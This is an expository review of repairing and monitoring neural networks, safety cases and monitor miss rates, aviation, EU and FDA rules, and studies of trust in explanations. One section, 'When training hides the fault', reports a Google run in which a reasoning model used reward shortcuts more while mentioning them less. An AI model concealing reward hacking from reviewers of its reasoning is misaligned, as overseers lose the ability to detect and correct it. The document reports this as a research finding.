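Leaving the detector unchanged can also lead to more false alarms as ordinary inputs drift. One fixed threshold, designed to flag 10% of ordinary inputs, flagged 19.4% after such a drift. Balachandran gives a way to correct the threshold without labels, but it typically catches only about two thirds of the novel inputs that an ideally set threshold would catch. The paper proves that some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, because without labels a harmless drift in ordinary inputs can look identical to the arrival of novel ones.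 The person who labels inputs in active monitoring is slow and expensive, but her labels supply information that no amount of unlabelled data can replace.

### Correcting listed failures by changing weights

To repair a network, engineers start from a list of failures and look for a small change to the weights that corrects them. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the change should be small so that the rest of the safety case (the argument that the system is safe enough to use) still holds.

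*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing networks that classify text. The method changes the weights of only the layer just before the final one. It takes a list of failures to correct and a list of right answers to protect. For each example, it subtracts the highest score of any other class from the score of the desired class, so a positive gap means that the network gives the desired answer. It then looks for the smallest change to the weights that raises the gap to at least 1.0 for every failure and keeps it at 0.3 or more for every protected example.

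Suppose the gaze network answers "road" for a driver who is looking at his lap. The score for "lap" is 0.5 below the score for "road", so the gap is −0.5 and has to rise by 1.5, to 1. To keep the example small, suppose the engineer may change only two weights, by amounts *u* and *v*. These changes raise the gap for this image by 2*u* + *v*. They also lower the gap for a protected image, which starts at 0.8, by *u*.

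- If she considers only the failure, the smallest change is *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.3. This corrects the failure but lowers the protected gap to 0.2, which is too small.
- If she considers both images, the smallest change is *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.5. The failure's gap rises to 1.0 and the protected gap falls to exactly 0.3.

In a real network, the gaps don't change in exact proportion to the weights. WARP therefore changes the weights, recalculates the effects and repeats until the actual network meets the target for every listed failure. This took four to six rounds in the experiments.

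For each corrected example, WARP calculates a distance within which changes to the values entering the repaired layer are guaranteed not to alter the answer. This distance doesn't translate directly into a number of changed words, or of changed pixels in a gaze image, because the earlier layers transform the input before it reaches the repaired layer.

### What a repair can break

Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on two networks, DistilBERT and BERT, and two tasks: judging whether a review was positive and judging whether one sentence followed from another. The failures were texts altered to fool a network. The table shows the results for DistilBERT on reviews.

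| Method | Listed failures corrected | Protected answers still right | Other held-out texts right | New altered texts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of a small add-on to one layer (LoRA) | 75.9% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary training of all layers | 100% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| WARP | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |

WARP corrected every listed failure and kept every protected answer in all four combinations of network and task. It also did best on new altered texts, where the original network had scored 22.3%. But the network had answered all the held-out texts in the fourth column correctly just before the repair, so any errors there were new. WARP introduced errors on 8.6% of these texts, and on between 7% and 16% across the four combinations. Without the protected list, accuracy on these texts fell almost to zero.

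A change confined to one layer can thus have effects far beyond the listed failures. The guarantee also doesn't cover other failures with the same cause. On the sentence task, the repaired networks handled every listed failure correctly but only 44% and 48% of new altered texts. A stronger guarantee would cover every input in a region instead of a list. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* defines repair in this way, but an engineer would first have to describe the region mathematically. Nobody can write "all faces with glare on the glasses" as a set of limits on pixels.

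Repairing image networks is similarly difficult. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on five image collections, using separate data for repair and testing. A method corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. Ten of those 11 cases involved methods that retrain or adjust the whole network, such as HUDD, the clustering method described in the previous section.

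The methods also created new errors. On average, those that changed the whole network turned 1.94% of all test predictions from right to wrong, compared with 1.72% for methods that changed selected neurons and 0.94% for those that changed selected layers. In a fleet that records 100,000 images a day, 1.94% would mean 1,940 new errors a day, though the repaired network might correct more old ones than that. Repair tended to work less well on larger networks. One method corrected over 70% of the errors in an eight-layer network for digits but less than 3% in a 69-layer network for photographs.

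Repairs can work much better when the network is small and the fault is precise. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of networks that decide when to escalate a medical request. It removed all 16 detected flaws, and 14 of the repairs broke no correct decision in the main test. But every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely. In the two networks that failed only partly, almost all the errors were missed escalations, the more dangerous kind. Cars often use low-precision arithmetic to save computing power, so the engineer should test the repaired network in the form the car will run.

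### Penalising reliance on an irrelevant feature

Sometimes the engineer knows which feature misleads the network but has no short list of failures. Suppose a reliable explanation shows that the gaze network treats a reflection on the glasses as evidence for "road". She can retrain it with a penalty for using the reflection. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) summarizes a well-known version called Right for the Right Reasons. It adds a term to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

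total loss = task loss + *λ* × (sensitivity to the irrelevant feature)²

The sensitivity is the gradient, meaning how much the prediction changes when the feature changes slightly, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set of weights has a task loss of 0.20 and a sensitivity to the reflection of 0.8, and another has a task loss of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.1. Ordinary training minimizes only the task loss, so it favors the first set. With *λ* = 0.5, the first set's total loss is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.52, and the second's is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.255. Training with the penalty therefore favors the second set, which fits the training images slightly worse but depends much less on the reflection.

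The engineer has to mark the reflection in the training images, and the sensitivity has to be a good measure of what the network uses. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that common heatmap methods are too unreliable to train against. Their method also makes the explanations more stable, and it reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

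Recent evidence suggests that the penalty often improves a network's explanations more than its accuracy. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, planted misleading features in images and compared several ways of training networks to ignore them. Penalties on explanations increased the share of importance that fell on the relevant parts of the image by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points if the misleading feature could be separated from the relevant part.

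For the gaze network, the engineer could add similar reflections to images from all five classes, so that a reflection no longer indicates "road". Given these results, she should probably try this before adding a penalty.

### When training hides the fault

A network can also satisfy a penalty on its explanations while continuing to use the shortcut. Something like this happened at Google with a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. The shortcut in this case was a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

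During the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

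Any training that rewards an explanation for looking right carries a similar risk, although a heatmap is not written reasoning and the gaze network might behave differently. The results of Dembinsky and colleagues fit this concern, but they could also mean that the penalties were weak. After such training, the engineer should judge the network by its outputs on images with and without the reflection. Any explanation she also uses as evidence should come from a method that the training did not use.

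### Checks after a change

The engineer should rerun the old tests to see whether the change broke anything, and compare the old and new networks image by image, because totals can hide new errors. If the number of correct answers rises from 9,500 to 9,550 out of 10,000, the new network may have corrected 150 errors and created 100. She should check whether the 100 new errors share a cause, such as partial forgetting of one class. The test set should also include blurred and noisy images, since You and colleagues found that HUDD made networks easier to fool with small changes to the input in every setting they tried.

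Even if none of 3,000 previously correct answers has become wrong after the repair, an engineer can be only 95% confident that the true rate of new errors is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 images a day, that could still mean up to about 100 new errors daily.

She should then run the network on the failures that prompted the change. Getting these right is a minimum requirement, because a network can memorize them. New cases with the same cause are a better test. If she has 200 failures with glare, she can use 150 for the repair and keep 50 from other drivers for this test. A network that gets all 150 right but only 25 of the 50 has mostly memorized the repair cases. Recording new drivers in low sun, with and without glasses, also helps in case the original 200 came from only a few cars.

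Finally, she has to refit the monitor, even if the repair left the layer that the monitor reads unchanged. The monitor compares each image with the training images of the predicted class, so a different prediction can change the score even when the features stay the same. She should recompute the cluster centres and radii with the new network, choose the threshold again, and measure false alarms and missed detections on labelled images that she did not use for fitting. Even if the new network makes fewer errors, more of them may reach drivers without an alarm if the monitor misses a larger share. For example, if errors fall from 1,000 to 600 but the share missed rises from 5% to 10%, the number of errors without an alarm rises from 50 to 60.

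## What regulators need to judge that safety is assured

After the engineer has retrained the gaze network and refitted its monitor, the authority that approved the car has to decide whether the car is still safe enough to sell. It needs both test results and an explanation of what each result is supposed to show. In safety-critical industries, the developer provides these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

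### From a claim to its evidence

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers build a safety case for a system that includes trained networks. They set safety requirements for the whole system, work out how each network could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that network. They then gather evidence that the network meets its requirements under stated conditions.

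For the gaze system, the main claim might be that the car either warns an inattentive driver or tells him that warnings are off, reliably enough for use on public roads. That claim rests on smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the listed conditions, the network misreads at most one image in 1,000 | Tests on labelled images of drivers who were not in the training data |
| The monitor raises an alarm for at least 95% of the images that the network misreads | Tests on misread images |
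| After an alarm, the car promptly shows the message that warnings are off | Tests of the car's ordinary software |
| Drivers understand the message and stop relying on the chime | Trials with drivers |
| All of this stays true after release | Logs, labelled samples from the road and a plan for responding to alarms |

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the monitor might catch every error, but the message might appear too late to help.

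The "listed conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), the range of circumstances for which the carmaker designed the system. The safety case covers only these conditions, so the car needs a way to detect when it has left them, which a monitor can provide. The carmaker can also use the monitor's logs to check the assumptions behind the safety case. If it assumed that one driver in a hundred wears tinted glasses, but the figure appears from the logs to be one in ten, its tests no longer represent the drivers using the system. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use. They also want an update strategy that sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the underlying problem.

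A network can fail inside its design domain as well as outside it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, which has Chinese signs outside its design domain. The detector may also have failed to learn some European signs, either because the training data contained few examples or because of the settings its developers chose for training. A check on the car's location would reveal only the risk of Chinese signs. A monitor that measures how similar a sign is to the training data might also catch the rare European signs, but it could easily miss a failure caused by the training settings if the data contained many similar signs. A regulator who learns that a car can detect when it has left its design domain still doesn't know how it handles errors inside that domain.

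### The share of errors that the monitor misses

The most important number about the monitor is the share of the network's errors that it misses. Suppose the network misreads one image in 1,000. If the monitor misses 5% of those errors, one image in 20,000 is an uncaught error. If it misses 40%, one image in 2,500 is an uncaught error, which is eight times as many with the same network.

A monitor's miss rate depends on which images it is tested on. Suppose half of a network's errors occur on novel images, and the monitor misses 5% of those errors. The other half occur on images that look familiar, and it misses 75% of those. A test that uses only novel images would give a miss rate of 5%, but the monitor misses 40% of all the network's errors. Many of the detector scores in earlier sections come from tests on novel images, so a regulator can't simply use them in a safety case. She needs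 a miss rate measured on images that this particular network got wrong.

### How many errors a claim requires

A monitor with a miss rate of *m* catches *n* independent errors in a row with a probability of (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the carmaker needs a test that a monitor with a 1% miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

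The carmaker therefore needs 299 errors, with an alarm on every one. If it plans a test that allows one miss, it needs 473 errors. The weaker claim in the table, a miss rate below 5%, requires 59 errors with no misses.

A good monitor can easily fail this test. A monitor that misses 0.5% of errors, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row. The carmaker may then be tempted to test again and report only the test it passed. A monitor with a 1% miss rate passes about one test in 20, but if the carmaker runs five tests on fresh errors, the monitor has about a 22% chance of passing at least one. The regulator should ask for the results of every test.

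Errors are also hard to collect when the network makes few of them. At one error in 1,000 images, finding 299 would take about 299,000 independent labelled images. The carmaker can speed this up by recording in difficult conditions, such as low sun with tinted glasses, but the measured miss rate then applies to the mix of errors collected this way. The safety case needs a further argument that errors on the road are similar. If many errors on the road have a cause that nobody thought to record, the 299 collected errors provide no evidence about how often the monitor misses them.

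### Why frames from one drive are not independent

A camera that takes 30 images a second records 300 in ten seconds of glare. If the network misreads them all and the monitor raises an alarm each time, the carmaker has 300 caught errors. But they all come from one driver, one pair of glasses and one angle of the sun, and neighbouring images are so alike that the monitor's response to one almost determines its response to the next.

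Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such data are worth with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of images, *k* is the number from each stretch and *ρ* is the correlation between the monitor's results within a stretch. With a correlation of 0.9, 300 images from one stretch are worth 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent cases. Ten images from each of 30 stretches are worth about 33. It is safest to count each stretch as one case, or each driver if the same person appears in several.

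The bunching of errors also affects how dangerous an error rate is for a driver. At 30 images a second, one uncaught error in 20,000 images could mean a single misread image every 11 minutes, which would do little harm because the chime depends on two seconds of output. It could also mean ten straight seconds of uncaught errors every 56 hours of driving, and ten seconds without a warning could be fatal. The safety case should therefore state how often the car goes more than, say, two seconds with neither a correct answer nor an alarm.

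Retraining the network can leave less evidence about the monitor. Suppose the new network correctly reads 200 of the 299 images that the old one got wrong. Those 200 can no longer show whether the monitor catches the new network's errors. Even if the monitor catches the errors on all of the other 99, the carmaker can claim only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The car may well be safer, because its network makes fewer errors, but the carmaker has to find new errors before it can again claim a miss rate below 1%.

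### What explanations add

A measured miss rate applies to the test conditions, and explanations can help a regulator judge whether it will hold under other conditions. For example, heatmaps of the factory monitor that Kauffmann and colleagues studied showed that it relied on fine detail. A regulator who saw them would know to ask how the monitor performs on smoother images.

Explanations also make incidents easier to trace. If a driver crashes while the attention warnings are off, an investigator will want to know whether glare, a dirty lens or a fault in the monitor switched them off. When the carmaker later retrains the network, an explanation lets it give a specific reason that the regulator can check against the data, such as reflections on glasses. An increase in alarms could be given as the reason for almost any change.

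An explanation can weaken a safety case more easily than it can strengthen one. If a well-tested explanation traces alarms to one camera's noise, that is enough to cast doubt on a claim about every camera. But even a hundred sensible explanations don't establish the monitor's miss rate, because they all come from inputs that raised an alarm.

Engineers working on certification separated explainability from the assessment of probabilities early on. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which drew on experts from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, lists them as two of seven main challenges. Progress on one therefore does not remove the need for the other. EASA similarly treats confidence in a system's performance as a precondition for explaining it.

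### Whether a monitor only moves the burden

A sceptical regulator might object that a monitor only moves the problem. A carmaker that could not show that its network was safe enough now has to show that the monitor works. If the monitor is itself a trained network, such as an autoencoder, nobody can list the inputs on which it will fail either.

This is a good objection to a safety case that treats the monitor as proof of safety. It is weaker when the carmaker assures the network and the monitor together, because even an imperfect monitor can greatly reduce uncaught errors. If the network makes an error on one image in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, only one image in 20,000 has an uncaught error. The network would have to make one-twentieth as many errors to do as well alone, which may be much harder than building the monitor.

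A monitor's benefit depends on it and the network failing on different inputs. A reflection might produce the same internal values as real road, so that the network outputs "road" and a monitor that reads those values raises no alarm. Multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate from some other test would not account for these shared failures. The carmaker has to measure the miss rate on the network's actual errors, and measure it again whenever it changes the network or the monitor.

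The carmaker could also test the pair directly by counting only uncaught errors. To show with 95% confidence that these occur in fewer than one image in 20,000, it would need about 60,000 independent images with no uncaught errors. The table's approach, which tests the parts separately, needs 59 errors, all caught, to support a miss rate below 5%. At one error in 1,000 images, collecting those errors takes about 59,000 images, so this approach saves work only if the carmaker can find errors faster by looking in difficult conditions. It then has to defend its choice of conditions.

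The regulator also has to limit false alarms. In the fleet example from the first section, 5.9% of images raised an alarm. If the warnings switch off at each alarm, the safety case must show that the driver can manage without them. The next section covers experiments on whether people do manage.

### What EASA expects in aviation

EASA's 2024 guidance contains 19 objectives on explainability, several of which concern monitors. The first nine cover the needs of engineers, authorities and investigators, and the other ten cover those of users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The table shows the objectives that matter most for a monitor, such as one attached to a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images.

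| Objective | What the developer has to provide | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-03 | Documented methods that meet the stated needs for explanation | Engineers, authorities and investigators |
| EXP-04 and EXP-07 | A measure of confidence in the output, and a check that it stays within set limits | Engineers, and pilots where needed |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the design domain, in both range and distribution | Engineers, and pilots where needed |
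| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within the performance limits | Engineers, and pilots where needed |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Records of these checks and of the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Engineers and investigators |
| EXP-11 to EXP-17 | Explanations that are clear, relevant, timely, valid and suitably detailed | Pilots |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for responding to what the monitors report | Pilots |
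| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, in time to act on it | Pilots |

These objectives require monitoring and records of its results, but none explicitly requires a reason for each alarm. EXP-19 comes closest for pilots. A message such as "Runway view obscured, continue manually" would probably meet it without mentioning the monitor's score, because it reports the unsafe condition and leaves time to act. For engineers, EXP-09 covers the behaviour of the whole AI-based system. If the monitor is part of that system, its developer should record enough to explain an alarm later.

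Under EASA's guidance, recorded data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and the sequence of inputs and outputs during it and, as far as possible, before it. The data should also show trends over longer periods. EASA intends these records to help operators monitor the safety of daily use, developers look for problems such as drift, and investigators reconstruct accidents. For accident investigations, an airborne system needs to store the data in a crashworthy memory.

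To meet these expectations, an alarm log needs to hold the images and the versions of the network and monitor that processed them, as well as the time and the score. An engineer can then recalculate an explanation months later, or produce a new one if a better method has appeared by then.

EXP-17 requires the developer to ensure that an explanation is valid, but EASA proposes no method for showing this. The removal tests described earlier could provide some of the evidence. EASA does list heatmaps and a few other techniques as illustrative examples of what might meet EXP-03. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes more generally that regulators have set objectives without guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on approaches to explanation for different audiences, may help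 a developer choose methods.

EASA also lists which objectives apply again when a developer reuses a trained model after a change. If only the hardware that runs the model changes, the developer can keep much of the earlier evidence about data and training. The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording (EXP-04 to EXP-09) apply again after every kind of change on the list.

### Where the aviation rules stand

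None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. The proposal sets general standards, and a second one will apply them to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as planning to adjust the requirements to an AI system's level of authority and its effect on safety.

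EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its guidance in June and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or none. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft still separates explanations for users from explanations for developers and investigators. According to the post, developers could also gather evidence by running a system in "shadow operations". Developers of a landing aid could then collect independent errors from many flights before any pilot relied on it, which would help them reach the sample sizes calculated above.

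### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers many industries and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the management of road traffic. Suppose a company sells a network that spots stopped vehicles in a road tunnel so that staff can close the lane, and that it falls into this category. The main duties that concern the network's monitor are as follows.

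| Duty | What the Act requires | How the monitor's alarms fit in |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Alarms are an obvious event to record |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | The instructions should explain what an alarm means if staff see it |
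| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people in charge can detect anomalies, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system | Alarms can help staff detect anomalies |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | Alarms are one source of data, but they leave out missed errors |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | The provider reports serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them | An alarm alone is not a serious incident |

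The deadline for reports is shorter after a death (ten days) or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (two days).

None of these articles requires an explanation of why a monitor raised an alarm. The Act requires information about the AI system and its output. If the tunnel staff see the alarms, the company could reasonably treat the alarms as part of that output and explain them in the instructions. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but that right covers the system's role in the decision and would not normally extend to a monitor's score.

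Article 73 also requires the provider, after a serious incident, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the tunnel network missed a stopped car and someone died, the company should preserve the network, the monitor and the logs before its engineers retrain anything.

Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, lawmakers must take the Act's technical requirements into account when they write the rules for vehicles and aviation. EASA accordingly presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes logging, transparency and human oversight. Post-market monitoring and incident reporting come later in the Act, so the maker of the gaze system would look first to vehicle approval rules for its duties after sale.

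The Act originally applied the duties to listed high-risk uses, such as road traffic management, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended these deadlines. The European Commission's proposal for that law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have made the duties apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and the member states can change a proposal before they adopt it, so a company should take its deadlines from the adopted law.

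### Agreeing on retraining in advance for medical devices

In the United States, a company that wants to make a significant change to a medical device usually has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Retraining a network can be such a change. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes as part of its application for the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

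A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells a network that finds nodules in lung scans and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The description of modifications would state that the company may retrain the network on scans from the new scanners. The modification protocol would set out how the company will collect and label the scans, retrain the network, test the result and deliver the update. The impact assessment would compare the benefits with the risks, such as worse performance on older scanners, and explain how the protocol controls those risks.

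The company has to choose the tests and passing scores before it knows the results. If the retrained network finds more nodules on the new scanners but falls below the agreed score on the old ones, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company could set the scores afterward, every retraining would tempt it to decide that the new errors don't matter.

The FDA's guidance doesn't require an explanation of a monitor's alarms, although a company could use alarms to decide when to start a planned retraining. The cause of the alarms can still determine whether the plan applies. The company can proceed if the alarms come from new scanners, but it may need a new application to retrain for patients with a type of implant that the plan doesn't mention. An explanation that passes the earlier tests would help tell these cases apart, but the hospital's record of which scanner took each image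 might be more reliable.

The AI Act has a narrower provision of this kind for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### What a dossier on one retraining should contain

EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. For a retraining prompted by alarms, a dossier with the following contents would answer most of those questions. Some items go beyond what the rules above require, and the examples come from the gaze network.

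1. The alarms that prompted the change, with their dates, images and scores, and the versions of the network, monitor and camera software. The dossier should state how many of the alarms people labelled and how many of those were true.
2. The explanation of the alarms and the results of the tests of its accuracy, including the comparison with random changes.
3. The evidence for the diagnosis, including the other causes that the engineers considered. A regulator should be able to see why they ruled out a faulty camera.
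4. The measures that protected drivers while the engineers worked, such as a stricter threshold, and any incidents that the carmaker reported.
5. The reasons for retraining instead of repairing the network, fixing the camera or resetting the threshold.
6. The source of the new images, the method of choosing and labelling them, and proof that no driver appears in both the training and the test data.
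7. A precise list of what changed in the network and in the monitor, with stored copies of the old versions.
8. A comparison of the old and new networks on the same images, with the number of errors corrected and the number introduced. Separate results for each lighting condition and type of eyewear should show whether one group of drivers lost accuracy.
9. The refitted monitor's miss rate on the new network's errors and its rate of false alarms. The carmaker should give the number of independent cases, the number of misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence and the results of every test it ran.
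10. The parts of the safety case that the change affects, with a statement for each of whether the old evidence still holds.
11. The legal basis for the change, which may be a plan that the regulator approved in advance or a new application.
12. The plan for releasing the update, including how many cars receive it first, which measurements would lead the carmaker to restore the old version, and who has the authority to do so.

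## Whether explanations give users justified trust

One sub-claim in the carmaker's safety case is that drivers understand the message that attention warnings are off and stop relying on the chime. This claim is about people, so tests of the network and the monitor cannot support it. The engineer who sorts alarms and the tunnel operator who decides whether to close a lane also have to judge alarms. An explanation helps them if it leads them to act on true alarms and dismiss false ones. Many experiments have tested explanations on users, but some measured only whether people trusted or followed the system.

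### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of explained alerts about computer intrusions, participants rated statements such as "The AI is dependable" and "I am wary of the AI". Reliance is behaviour, which studies usually measure by how often people follow the system. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

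An invented example shows how much these can differ. An operator reviews 100 alarms, 60 of them true, and accepts or dismisses each one. A decision is correct if the operator accepts a true alarm or dismisses a false one.

| | True alarms accepted (of 60) | False alarms accepted (of 40) | All alarms accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57 | 36 | 93 | 61 |
| Persuasive explanation | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
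| Explanation that exposes false alarms | 55 | 16 | 71 | 79 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator follows the monitor on 100 alarms instead of 93 and would probably report more trust, but she makes one fewer correct decision. With the explanation that exposes false alarms, she follows the monitor much less often and makes 18 more correct decisions. A study that measured only reliance would wrongly rank the persuasive explanation higher.

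The number of correct decisions is also an incomplete measure, because the better explanation leads her to dismiss five true alarms instead of three. If missing a true alarm does ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, the total harm is 66 units without an explanation, 66 with the better one and only 40 if she accepts every alarm. Accepting every alarm does the least harm once missing a true alarm is more than 4.8 times as harmful as acting on a false one. In that case the carmaker should have the car respond to every alarm automatically, which removes the need to persuade anyone.

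*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen of them reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can be high simply because people already knew the answer. Ten used a measure that requires people to answer once before they see the system's advice. It measures how often people switched to the system's answer when they were wrong and the system was right. A companion measure tracks how often people kept their answer when they were right and the system was wrong. An analyst who switched in 15 of 20 cases where she should have, and held firm in 4 of 10 where she should have, would score 75% and 40%. She usually accepted correct advice, but she also followed wrong advice more often than she resisted it.

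These measures suit an analyst at a desk better than a driver, who has formed no opinion about the camera before the alarm sounds. A study of drivers can instead record what share of true alarms and what share of false alarms they accept. In the example, the better explanation lowers acceptance of true alarms from 95% to 92% and of false alarms from 90% to 40%.

### Whether reliability caused the trust

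A person can trust a system as much as it deserves, but for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as a belief, held by someone who has something to lose, that a system will keep to a particular contract. For the gaze monitor, the contract might be that an alarm sounds whenever the camera misjudges where the user is looking. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract, so that a change in this ability would change the trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.

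One example of unwarranted trust is a user who believes a model's predictions because the interface looks good. The belief may still be correct, since a well-funded company may produce both a good interface and a good model. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction: trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A driver who trusts an excellent monitor because of its crisp graphics has the right amount of trust by luck. If an update makes the monitor worse, he will go on trusting it.

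The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change the system's actual reliability, and measure trust again. In the example, they could show the operator 100 more alarms, of which only 30 are true. If she accepts the same shares of true and false alarms as before, she will accept about 92 without an explanation, down from 93. With the persuasive explanation, she will accept all 100 again. With the explanation that exposes false alarms, she will accept about 56, down from 71. Her reliance changes substantially with the monitor's reliability only when the explanation exposes false alarms.

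Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing useful. This weakens much of the evidence. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, and about a third simulated the AI. Few participants stood to lose more than a small bonus.

### How explanations came to be suspected of causing over-reliance

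*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a statement of the system's confidence. Online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights of the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different.

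On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average did not show. The explanations worked much like the persuasive one in the worked example. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes.

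Bansal and colleagues then tried an adaptive explanation, which also highlighted the evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People followed uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt an answer still have to find the right one. Even so, when an expert wrote the adaptive explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of participants called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those shown only its confidence.

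Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before following an AI's advice, such as having them answer first. These measures reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when it made them perform better. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so similar measures in cars may not help all drivers.

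In the five studies of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. The paper therefore disputes the idea that over-reliance is a fixed habit of mind. People seem to weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they might gain by it, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough.

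### Sonographers, security staff and mushroom hunters

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each saw 65 images in three stages at least a day apart, first without a model's estimate, then with it, then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of training images that the model had matched to the new image.

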